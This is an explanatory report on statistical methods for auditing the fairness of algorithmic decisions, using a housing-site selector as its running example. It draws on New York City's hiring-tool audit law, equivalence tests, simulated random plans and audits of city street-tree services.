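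Readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. A p-value of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence if it comes from the only test, but the lowest p-value from 50 independent tests will be at least that low about 40 percent of the time by chance. The simplest protection is for the auditor to publish the list of groups, places and dates before the data arrive, and then report the results for all of them.

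### Monitoring that never stops

Repeated testing over time needs particular care because an audit can go on indefinitely. An auditor who adds each month's decisions to the file and repeats an ordinary 5 percent test has about a 19 percent chance of a false alarm within ten tests, and about 32 percent within 50. If the testing never ends, a false alarm is eventually certain. An agency that controls the schedule can use the same fluctuations to make a disparity look smaller, by publishing whenever the gap happens to be small.

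In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Ben Chugg and colleagues describe a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets that the system is unfair, at odds that would break even on average if it were fair. If the system is fair, the probability that the auditor's money will ever reach $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore raise a flag at $20 and keep the false alarm rate to at most 5 percent without setting an end date for the audit.

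Chugg and colleagues compare decisions about people in different groups, but the same principle works for building sites. Suppose the baseline is 41 percent, and the auditor suspects that the true chance of a new site being in a majority-minority tract is 30 percent. The auditor multiplies the money by 0.30/0.41, or 0.73, for each new site in such a tract, and by 0.70/0.59, or 1.19, for each site elsewhere. If the selector is fair, the average multiplier is 0.41 × 0.73 + 0.59 × 1.19, which is 1, so the auditor should not expect a profit.

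With ten sites in majority-minority tracts and 14 elsewhere on AURA's list, the dollar would shrink to 48 cents. The auditor would not flag the system, but could continue betting with the 48 cents on the next list. If the true chance were 30 percent, reaching $20 would take about 115 sites on average, or nearly five rounds of 24, and the first buildings might already have tenants by then.

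## What happened when New York City required published bias audits?

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish audits of the software they use to screen job applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law doesn't cover housing-site selectors such as AURA, but its auditors calculate the same selection rates and impact ratios, so it offers useful evidence of how well published outcome audits reassure the public.

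### What employers must calculate and publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) lets an employer use a screening tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit online. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

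The auditor calculates impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two, or 23 ratios. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected, but few employers interview exactly the top half. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, but 15 of the top 20 are men. The audit reports a perfect ratio of 1, but if the employer interviews the top 20, women's ratio is 5/15, or 0.33.

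Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In a sample audit that the city wrote to illustrate its rules, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American and Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group. Because they make up 0.7 percent of the sample, a real auditor could omit their ratio. This is somewhat reasonable, since one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

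But a group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether there is enough data. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, even though that is enough for a fairly precise estimate. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4 percent, so the auditor has to report a ratio for them. The federal special-education rule handles this better because it has states set a minimum number of children instead of a minimum share.

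Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish the exclusion for groups below 2 percent because it omits people the law should protect. By their census figures, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial men and women, six of the 14 combined race and sex groups, would each fall below 2 percent if a tool's applicants matched New York's population.

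A vendor can also pool data from employers that use its tool into a single audit. An employer can rely on that audit if it contributed some data or has never used the tool. The city sets no minimum contribution and does not require the jobs to be similar. An employer that supplied 50 of 100,000 records could reject every Black applicant without visibly changing the published ratio. The pymetrics data showed that pooling can hide disparities even when no employer intends it to.

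### What 116 audits contained

The city keeps no public collection of the audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching websites for them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

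In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate, because an audit with 23 ratios has many chances to produce a low one. In an earlier, smaller collection, Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3 percent, were below 0.8. If every ratio independently had a 2.3 percent chance of being that low, 42 percent of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

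All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone, which involve fewer and usually larger groups. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of the white rate. The others showed no clear pattern, so chance may explain some of them.

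Auditors did not apply the formula consistently. A correctly calculated impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. Some auditors chose a comparison group that did not have the highest rate, for instance because they excluded groups below 2 percent. Gerchick and colleagues left two tools out of their analysis of the ratios. These tools looked for plagiarism or analysed images, and applicants they "selected" were worse off.

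Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, which the city allows when an auditor judges there are too few real records. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so such an audit will look reassuring however the tool treats real people. For the remaining 9 percent, the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

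It was difficult to tell from the reports when data from several employers had been pooled. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

Some vendors and auditors drew much stronger conclusions than this evidence supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The audit's public version omitted the size of each group and whether any applicants' race or sex was unknown.

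### How missing data can reverse a result

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of the audits, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The city does not let auditors use software to infer the missing demographics. Auditors must leave these applicants out of the ratios and publish how many there were.

The city's sample audit reports an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants (170 of 390 selected, against 412 of 797 white applicants), but this excludes 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the Black selection rate would fall from 43.6 to 41.3 percent and the ratio would drop just below 0.8.

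Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move the published ratios. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate must lie between

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes it selected all of them. The researchers divided both limits by the highest published selection rate. The table shows this calculation for the city's example.

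| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Ratio to the white rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| 22 are Black, all rejected | 41.3% | just under 0.80 |
| 38 are Black, all rejected | 39.7% | 0.77 |
| All are Black, all rejected | 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All are Black, all selected | 65.6% | 1.27 |

In the last row, Black applicants have the highest rate, which gives White applicants an impact ratio of 0.79. The audit would therefore suggest adverse impact on White applicants instead.

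When Gerchick and colleagues assumed all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the published ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, 28 percent did. They doubt that either assumption holds.

Both percentages are based on lower limits, which describe the worst case, so neither is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. In the city's example, if the 250 applicants of unknown race had the same racial mix as the others, about 38 of them would be Black. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the tool selected at most six of those 38, or 16 percent, compared with 44 percent of the Black applicants whose race is known. That could happen if people who withhold their race differ in other ways, but it would be a large difference.

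An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows which of these applicants the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing how many were selected, which the law does not require. Suppose the tool selected 120 of the 250. Then at most 130 could be rejected Black applicants and at most 120 could be selected Black applicants, so the range shrinks from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10. These limits assume that the white selection rate stays the same. If the 120 selected applicants were all white and the 130 rejected applicants were all Black, the white rate would rise and the ratio would be 0.56.

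### Employers that posted no audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits the way a job seeker might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

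These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

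An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The sample consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers had added employers already known to have posted audits, so the true rate of posting may be lower than 18 in 391.

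### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

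One company can have several of these 17 potential violations, so they may involve fewer than 17 companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law. All 32 companies had posted something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted nothing.

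The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relied mainly on complaints, and many complaints probably never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls did not reach the department. Job seekers also had to know that an employer was using such a tool before they could complain about it.

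The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department would not commit to searching for violations when no one had complained, or to fully investigating those the Comptroller had found.

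The law remained in effect in 2026. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's review as the main development in New York. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, advises businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The advice covers the department's work in general, so it is not evidence that hiring audits have become a priority. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees.

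### Aiming at the audit instead of at fairness

Local Law 144 lets organisations improve their published number without making their hiring fairer, as critics of such measures fear. An employer can choose which months of data to use, as long as the summary states the source, or rely on a pooled audit in which its own data has little effect on the result.

A vendor could also adjust the tool's scores. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67, and 15 of the top 20 applicants are men. The vendor adds a few points to the scores of women just below the median, so that ten of them change places with ten men just above it. The ratio rises to 1, but an employer that interviews the top 20 will still see the same 15 men and five women.

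Employers may find it simpler to keep a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. The employer did not respond when the researchers asked about the report, and may have stopped using the tool.

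Employers have a financial reason to withhold a low ratio, since a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. At $1,500 a day, the fine for posting nothing is at most $547,500 a year. To use invented probabilities, suppose an employer sees a 1 percent chance of paying that fine if it posts nothing, and an added 2 percent chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit if it posts the ratio. Posting nothing would then cost about $5,500 on average, compared with $20,000 for posting. The actual probabilities may differ, but weak enforcement keeps the expected fine small.

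It is hard to measure how often employers do this. Nine of the 386 ratios in the earlier collection were low, as one would expect if employers published only good results. But more than half of the audits in the later, larger collection contained a low ratio, so employers and vendors do publish some unfavourable figures. The worst results could still be missing from both collections.

The best reply to the critics is that even weak disclosure gave researchers data they would not otherwise have had. Because the law requires auditors to count applicants whose race or sex is unknown, Gerchick and colleagues could test how much the missing data might change the ratios. They also released their dataset and code. The 32 companies that the city and the Comptroller examined came from lists compiled by the American Civil Liberties Union, where Gerchick works, and by researchers at Cornell.

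The law may also have changed what some employers do. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is to make employers measure their results and ask whether they need the software. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others had done the same, even though the city had taken no enforcement action by then. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because the law does not require audits of the human decisions that replace the tools.

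The reply convincingly defends publishing the data. It is a much weaker argument that a published audit should reassure applicants, because researchers mostly learned from the data that the audits could not support the claims made about them.

### Which lessons apply to housing sites?

Pooling would be just as misleading for a site selector. A vendor with eight client cities could publish an average that matched the cities' combined population even if one city put nearly all its sites in poor neighbourhoods and another put almost none there. The median would be an even worse cutoff than it is in hiring, because AURA reportedly chose about 0.2 percent of the parcels it searched. Knowing which neighbourhoods scored in the top half would reveal very little about where the housing went.

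Letting organisations decide whether a rule covers them causes the same problem in government. The New York City Housing Authority reported that it used no algorithmic tools in 2025, and that report is as hard to interpret as an employer's missing audit.

Auditors in both fields also depend on data from the organisation they are auditing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells auditing software, suspect that the applicants in some New York audits came from elsewhere, based on the population figures. They suggest that regulators rerun a small random sample of audited systems to check the data. A city could do this with a site selector if it kept the list of parcels and the settings used to produce the recommendations.

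Missing demographic data is less of a problem for sites than for applicants, because census estimates exist for every tract. An auditor who wants to know who moved in will still lack some data, since some tenants will not give their race. A closer equivalent to a missing applicant is a parcel that the city's records omit or wrongly mark as ineligible. If most such parcels are in one kind of neighbourhood, the eligible pool will be as distorted as a list of applicants with many people missing.

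A city also can't hide where it builds housing as easily as an employer can hide whom it rejected, so outsiders can run the comparison themselves. The city can more easily withhold the list of eligible parcels, so a disclosure law for housing would add most by requiring the city to publish that list.

An annual audit suits hiring better than housing. An employer that finds a problem can change its software before the next group of applicants, but a city can't move housing once it is built. An audit of housing sites therefore has to come before construction, when the city can still change the list of sites.

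## What would an audit need in order to support a claim of fairness?

A finding of no significant disparity is consistent with fairness, but it may also be consistent with serious bias. Ten of AURA's 24 sites are in majority-minority tracts. A fair selector could produce that result, but an ordinary significance test would not rule out a selector that gives each site a 30 or a 55 percent chance of being in such a tract.

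Researchers often mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of no difference. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain that no standard test can show that a difference is exactly zero. A test can show that a difference is too small to matter if someone first decides what counts as too small.

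### The equivalence test

In an equivalence test, the auditor starts by assuming that the disparity is unacceptably large and needs enough data to reject that assumption. The method comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works like an existing one. According to Tomek and colleagues, the usual standard is that the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs' average measurements must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

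For AURA's list and the relative 20 percent band, the steps are:

1. Set the limits. Twenty percent either side of 41 percent gives 32.8 and 49.2 percent.
2. Suppose the true chance for each site is at the lower limit. Ten or more of 24 sites would then be in majority-minority tracts 24 percent of the time.
3. Suppose it is at the upper limit. Ten or fewer would be in such tracts 30 percent of the time.
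4. Accept the claim of fairness only if both probabilities are below 5 percent.

Neither test is close to passing, so the data do not support the claim. An auditor can reach the same conclusion by checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval fits inside the band. The interval is 90 rather than 95 percent because each of the two tests is one-sided at the 5 percent level. Here it runs from about 25 to 60 percent, far wider than the band.

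For the 20-point band, the two probabilities are 1.8 and 4.3 percent, so AURA's list barely passes. With eleven sites out of 24, it would have failed, even though that share is only 5 points above the baseline.

No list of 24 sites could pass under the relative band, because the auditor would need at least 13 sites in majority-minority tracts to rule out a true chance of 32.8 percent and at most 7 to rule out 49.2 percent.

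### How many sites would certify a selector?

If the selector has no bias at all, the number of sites needed for an 80 percent chance of passing is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*d*²

where *b* is the baseline share and *d* is the distance from the baseline to either limit. The 1.645 sets the error rate of each test at 5 percent. The 1.282 comes from dividing the 20 percent chance of failure equally between the two tests. Lakens gives the version for comparing two samples, which needs twice as many observations in each because both are subject to chance.

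| Tolerance around a 41% baseline | Sites needed | Rounds of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 52 | 3 |
| 10 points | 207 | 9 |
| 8.2 points (the relative 20% band) | about 310 | 13 |
| 5 points | about 830 | 35 |

Under the relative band, an audit would need about 1,120 sites for a group that makes up 16 percent of the baseline, and about 4,070 for a group that makes up 5 percent.

These figures are optimistic because few selectors match the baseline exactly. If the true chance were 37 percent, which is well inside the relative band, the auditor would need about 820 sites to show that the chance was not below 32.8 percent.

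The tolerance should depend on how much harm a gap does, not on the number of sites, even if the city then has too little data to show that the gap is within it. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better guide set the tolerance at the smallest effect they have enough data to study. A city with 24 sites that followed this advice would tolerate a gap of 29 percentage points, and could certify a selector that put anywhere from 12 to 70 percent of its sites in majority-minority tracts.

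### Pass, fail or not enough information

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) build an audit procedure around the equivalence test, with three verdicts. A system passes if the whole confidence interval is inside the tolerance band and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

| Verdict for a list of 24 sites | Relative 20% band | 20-point band |
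|---|---|---|
| Pass | No possible count | 9 or 10 sites in majority-minority tracts |
| Fail | 0–3 or 17–24 | 0–1 or 19–24 |
| Insufficient information | 4–16 | 2–8 or 11–18 |

A fair lottery would end in "insufficient information" more than 99 percent of the time under the relative band and would pass only 32 percent of the time under the 20-point band.

Huang and Hooker tried the procedure on car insurance in Illinois, where data are easier to get. They used 31,382 quotes from 34 insurers in 923 zip codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. An insurer could pass only if, after allowing for local risk, the price gap between minority and white zip codes was small both in dollars and as a ratio. All 34 failed. Drivers in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes with comparable risk.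 The insurance industry has objected that the measure of local risk, an average of claims costs across insurers, is a poor substitute for each company's own estimates. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not as proof of intent.

A regulator who wants to punish a violation needs a different test from a vendor who wants a certificate. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, assume that the disparity is tolerable unless the data rule that out. They calculate a lower bound for the disparity, and the auditor certifies a violation only if that bound is above the tolerable limit. If the bound is above zero but below the limit, there is probably some disparity, but the auditor has not shown that it is too large.

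For early warnings, Tang and colleagues propose more sensitive tests that miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the limit. A city can sensibly use all three standards: a sensitive one to decide where to look, a strict one before penalising anybody, and an equivalence test before calling a selector fair. A small sample makes the last two harder to meet, so an agency with little data is less likely to be penalised but should not be certified as fair.

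### Why every group can be tested without a correction

Auditors have to correct for the number of tests when they search many groups for a disparity, but not when they certify a selector only if every group passes.

Suppose an auditor runs an equivalence test on each of ten groups, and the selector treats one group unacceptably. The auditor would wrongly certify the selector only if all ten groups passed, including that one. That group has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is also at most 5 percent. For the same reason, the two one-sided tests that make up an equivalence test can each be run at the full 5 percent significance level.

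Statisticians call this the intersection-union method. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, distinguish it from the union-intersection method, in which the individual tests do need a stricter significance level. The agency would need that correction if it tested ten groups and then claimed to be fair to those that passed.

A fair selector often fails an audit that requires it to pass every test. If each of ten independent tests has an 80 percent chance of passing, all ten pass only 11 percent of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80 percent would require about 1.8 times as much data for each group. The smallest group usually determines how much data the audit needs, so a city may have to certify fairness only for the larger groups and state that it could not assess the others.

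### Comparing the list with random plans that obey the same rules

All these calculations compare the sites with a simple lottery, but a city can't choose sites freely. It has a budget, zoning rules and perhaps a minimum number of sites per district. An auditor can replace the lottery with random plans that satisfy the same requirements:

1. List every eligible lot with its cost, capacity, district and tract.
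2. Write each rule as a check that a computer can run on a whole plan.
3. Draw a plan at random and keep it if it passes every check. If almost none pass, start from a legal plan, swap one site at random, keep the swap only if the new plan is legal, and repeat many thousands of times.
4. Calculate the demographic measure for each plan.
5. Count how many of the *B* random plans are at least as extreme as the actual one. If there are *r* of them, the p-value is (1 + *r*)/(1 + *B*).

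The swapping method can get stuck among similar plans, so the auditor should repeat it from several different starting points.

A small example shows how much the rules can matter. A city with $7 million must choose three of six lots. The three lots in majority-minority tracts cost $1 million, $2 million and $2 million. The other three cost $3 million, $3 million and $4 million. Of the 20 possible plans, ten are affordable. One of these plans has three sites in majority-minority tracts, eight plans have two, and one plan has one. On average, 67 percent of the sites in an affordable plan are in majority-minority tracts, although half of the six lots are.

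Suppose the software picks the affordable plan with one site in a majority-minority tract. In a lottery that ignored cost, half of all plans would have at most one such site, so the choice would look ordinary. But among the ten affordable plans, it has the fewest such sites. Three sites are too few to prove anything, but affordable plans would be the right comparison for a larger programme.

This is a form of permutation test. If tract type plays no part in the choice, every legal arrangement of the "chosen" labels among the lots is equally likely, so the auditor can shuffle them. Statisticians call labels that can be swapped in this way exchangeable. Fisher's exact test is the special case in which the only rule is that the number of sites is fixed.

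A permutation test does not measure the size of a disparity, so an auditor of housing sites should report both the p-value and the gap. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models identical profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients under names associated with six combinations of race and sex. In two sets of results, scores varied widely across groups but in no consistent order, and the permutation test found no significant difference. In four sets of hiring results, the test detected a consistent difference that was too small to widen the spread beyond ordinary noise.

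### What redistricting experts learned from simulated maps

American courts have seen many such comparisons in disputes over electoral districts. According to *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021), the idea of drawing random district maps by computer dates from the 1960s, and Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden later proposed comparing a real map with many random ones. According to *A Comparison of Metrics for the Identification of Partisan Gerrymandering* (2021), the usual practice is to generate at least 1,000 maps that could legally be enacted and check whether the real one is an outlier. *Simulated redistricting plans for the analysis and evaluation of redistricting* (2022) compares an enacted congressional map with 5,000 alternatives, and warns against comparing maps directly across states. A vendor with eight client cities should similarly compare each city's list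 with random plans for that city.

Opposing experts often disagree about which rules to include in simulations. *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* (2022) notes that early simulations usually ignored limits on splitting counties, so the random maps did not resemble legal ones. It also criticises witnesses who treat any departure from the average of the simulated maps as bias, since most random maps depart from the average too.

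Simulation does not determine how extreme a plan must be before it is unacceptable, so a city would have to set its own tolerance. *Recombination* (2019), which introduces a widely used way of generating maps, recounts that the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal courts could not decide "how much is too much". The method remained in use in state courts and for screening new maps.

The comparison's main weakness is that it treats the rules as fair. An outlier is evidence that a plan departs from "the baseline represented by the ensemble", as *Projective Averages for Summarizing Redistricting Ensembles* (2024) puts it, but the ensemble has any bias that the rules have. In the six-lot city, a plan with two of its three sites in majority-minority tracts looks typical because the budget pushed housing towards the cheap land there.

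The auditor can measure each rule's effect by dropping one rule at a time. Without the budget limit, the average share in the six-lot city falls from 67 to 50 percent, so the budget accounts for 17 percentage points. Imanov and colleagues already had software close to what this requires, because they compared the quality of AURA's choices with that of random feasible plans. The demographics of those plans would have been a better baseline than those of the whole city.

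Random plans are also usually worse, so a good plan may be an outlier for legitimate reasons. An auditor can allow for this by keeping only the random plans that do about as well as the chosen one on cost and access to transit. If hundreds of these have a more even distribution, the city could have chosen one while giving up very little on either measure. That is close to the "equally effective alternative" that a plaintiff can use to win a disparate impact case.

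### What to fix before seeing the list

An agency can get a favourable result from an honest calculation if it picks the method after the software runs. With five possible baselines, two ways of summarising tracts, three meanings of 20 percent, and a list from before or after public comment, there are 60 ways to audit the same programme. Before the software runs, the city should therefore publish the baseline, the groups, the measure, the threshold, the dates and which version of the list counts.

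In *Freeze, Validate, Report*, Teusch and Keszöcze (2026) worked out such a procedure for transport authorities choosing where to put shared-mobility stations. In their opening example, plan 1 leaves one neighbourhood 0 metres from a station and another 1,000 metres away, an average of 500. Plan 2 is better, with distances of 400 and 500 metres and an average of 450. But if an analyst scores each plan only on the neighbourhood it serves best, plan 1 looks better, with a distance of 0 metres against 400. Both distances are correct, but the analyst is no longer judging the two plans on the same evidence.

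To prevent this, the authority first records which trips, groups, map areas and candidate sites it will use, and how it will rank the plans. The analyst then scores every plan on the same set of trips and selects one by the recorded rule. Finally, the program reports the selected plan's results once on a later set of trips, without choosing again.

Teusch and Keszöcze tested this on taxi trips in Porto from 2013 and ride-hail trips in Chicago from 2022. Each of seven methods chose 200 station sites from 300 candidates. For each trip, they added the distances from its start and end to their nearest stations. They grouped trips by the social and economic conditions of the area where the trip began. The rule favoured the plan whose worst-served group had the lowest 90th-percentile distance, which is the distance that 90% of the group's trips don't exceed.

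In Porto, the rule chose IFkCO, a method that aims to give each trip a station within a reasonable local distance but can ignore some outliers. Its worst-group figure was 885 metres, and 872 metres on the later trips. In Chicago, IFkCO had the best figure for all trips together, 1,272 metres, but its worst-group figure was 11,547 metres. There the rule chose Grid, a simple method that puts stations in busy areas, whose worst-group figure was 1,735 metres. An authority that ranked plans by the overall figure would have chosen IFkCO.

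The winners were sensitive to other choices as well.

| Evidence used | Porto | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 300 candidate sites | IFkCO | Grid |
| 600 candidate sites | Grid | Priority |
| Same hour on different dates | Not tested | Priority |

In the original Chicago comparison, Priority, a method that concentrates on the worst-off group relative to a reference plan, lost to Grid by only 22 metres. When Teusch and Keszöcze resampled the trips, the difference ranged from 111 metres in Grid's favour to 229 metres in Priority's. The smallest group had 159 trips, so about 16 trips determined its figure. Fixing the rule in advance made the choice between the methods traceable but not reliable.

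A promise to set the rules in advance also needs proof of when they were set. Teusch and Keszöcze saved a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that the hashes do not prove when they made their choices, and say that a city should publish its rules with a timestamp from an outside body. Neither Porto nor Chicago took part in the study, and the candidate sites were places where trips began or ended rather than plots where a city could build.

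### Need, quality and errors: New York's street trees

Even a well-specified comparison of sites covers only one decision. New York's parks department looks after about 700,000 street trees and receives about 100,000 reports a year of hanging branches and other problems. For each report, it decides whether to inspect, whether to order work, and whether and when to finish that work. Laufer, Pierson and Garg audited all of these decisions in *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines*, using more than 100,000 reports and the department's internal records.

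Laufer and colleagues compared census tracts by median income. They also adjusted for risk, because a simple comparison could mislead if trees in one area are older and more dangerous. Inspectors rate the risk of each tree they visit. For trees nobody had inspected, the researchers trained a model to predict the rating from the type of complaint, the location, the month and other data.

| Decision | Reports compared | Who did better at the same level of risk |
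|---|---|---|
| Whether to inspect | All | Lower-income tracts |
| How soon to inspect | Inspected | Higher-income tracts |
| Whether to order work | Inspected | Higher-income tracts |
| Whether to finish the work | Work ordered | Higher-income tracts |
| How soon to finish it | Work finished | Higher-income tracts |

After an inspection, a neighbourhood with 10 percent more income could expect the work about two days sooner. An auditor who examined only whether a tree was inspected would have concluded that the department favoured poorer areas. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the inspection stage may look better because earlier audits had concentrated on it.

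Modest differences at several stages can build up. Suppose richer and poorer areas each send 1,000 reports. The city inspects 70 percent of reports from poorer areas and 60 percent from richer ones. It then orders work after 40 and 50 percent of those inspections, respectively, and finishes 70 and 85 percent of the orders. Poorer areas get more inspections (700 against 600) but fewer finished jobs (196 against 255). The impact ratio for finished jobs is 0.77, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

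The tree results are preliminary, and the first row of the table is the least certain. The department rates only the trees it inspects, so nobody knows the true risk of the rest. The model's predictions also used neighbourhood demographics, which makes it harder to separate the effect of risk from that of income. And the audit starts from residents' reports, so it can't count dangerous trees that nobody reported.

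An audit of housing sites would need similar additions. Besides measuring need, the auditor should follow each site from recommendation through approval and financing to the finished building, since a site provides no housing if it is never funded. The audit should also cover quality, including rents, flat sizes and how long tenants wait for repairs. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024), a study done with the parks department, examined past response times by borough, type of problem and period, and a housing agency could publish repair times in the same form.

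Errors are the hardest thing to measure, because no one learns how a rejected lot would have turned out. The city could ask planners to assess a random sample of rejected lots without seeing the software's decision, then compare how often the software rejected lots they considered good in each type of tract. The planners may share the software's biases, but their assessments would give the city some evidence about lots it did not choose.

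### What a city with few sites can afford

A city that picks 24 sites a year would need 13 years to certify its selector under the relative band, and it would probably replace the software several times in that period. It could meet the 20-point band by pooling three years of selections, but that band is too loose to be reassuring when the homes will stand for decades.

Rerunning the software is a faster way to get more data. Imanov and colleagues report that AURA takes 3.2 seconds to produce a new plan after a planner changes the weights. At that speed, an auditor could generate 10,000 plans in about nine hours, each from a different random selection of the available parcels. Because plans drawn from the same parcels overlap, they would provide far less information than 10,000 independent rounds. They would still show whether the software tends to avoid certain neighbourhoods, even though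 the final list has only 24 sites. The vendor would have to give the auditor access, which a city can require in the contract.

If the software scores individual lots, the auditor can also compare the scores of similar lots in different tracts, which provides thousands of observations instead of 24. The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty can be badly wrong for these comparisons, because the same lot always gets the same score and the errors are not random. In the insurance data, Huang and Hooker found that correcting the formula changed the standard errors by up to a factor of 2.6, in either direction.

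These checks could support a claim about the software, but the list that officials approve may still be too short to support a conclusion. If so, the city should report that the result is inconclusive. For AURA's list, it should say that ten of 24 sites are in majority-minority tracts, but that the underlying chance of selecting such a site could be anywhere from about 25 to 60 percent. That range is too wide to show whether the selector stays within 20 percent of the baseline.

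Construction should continue after an inconclusive result, since families need the homes and waiting would not produce an answer soon, but the city and the vendor should not advertise the selector as fair. Huang and Hooker recommend deciding in advance what to do after such a result, such as collecting more data or moving to a closer review. Without a plan, an agency could split its programme into small rounds, each with too few sites to fail the audit.
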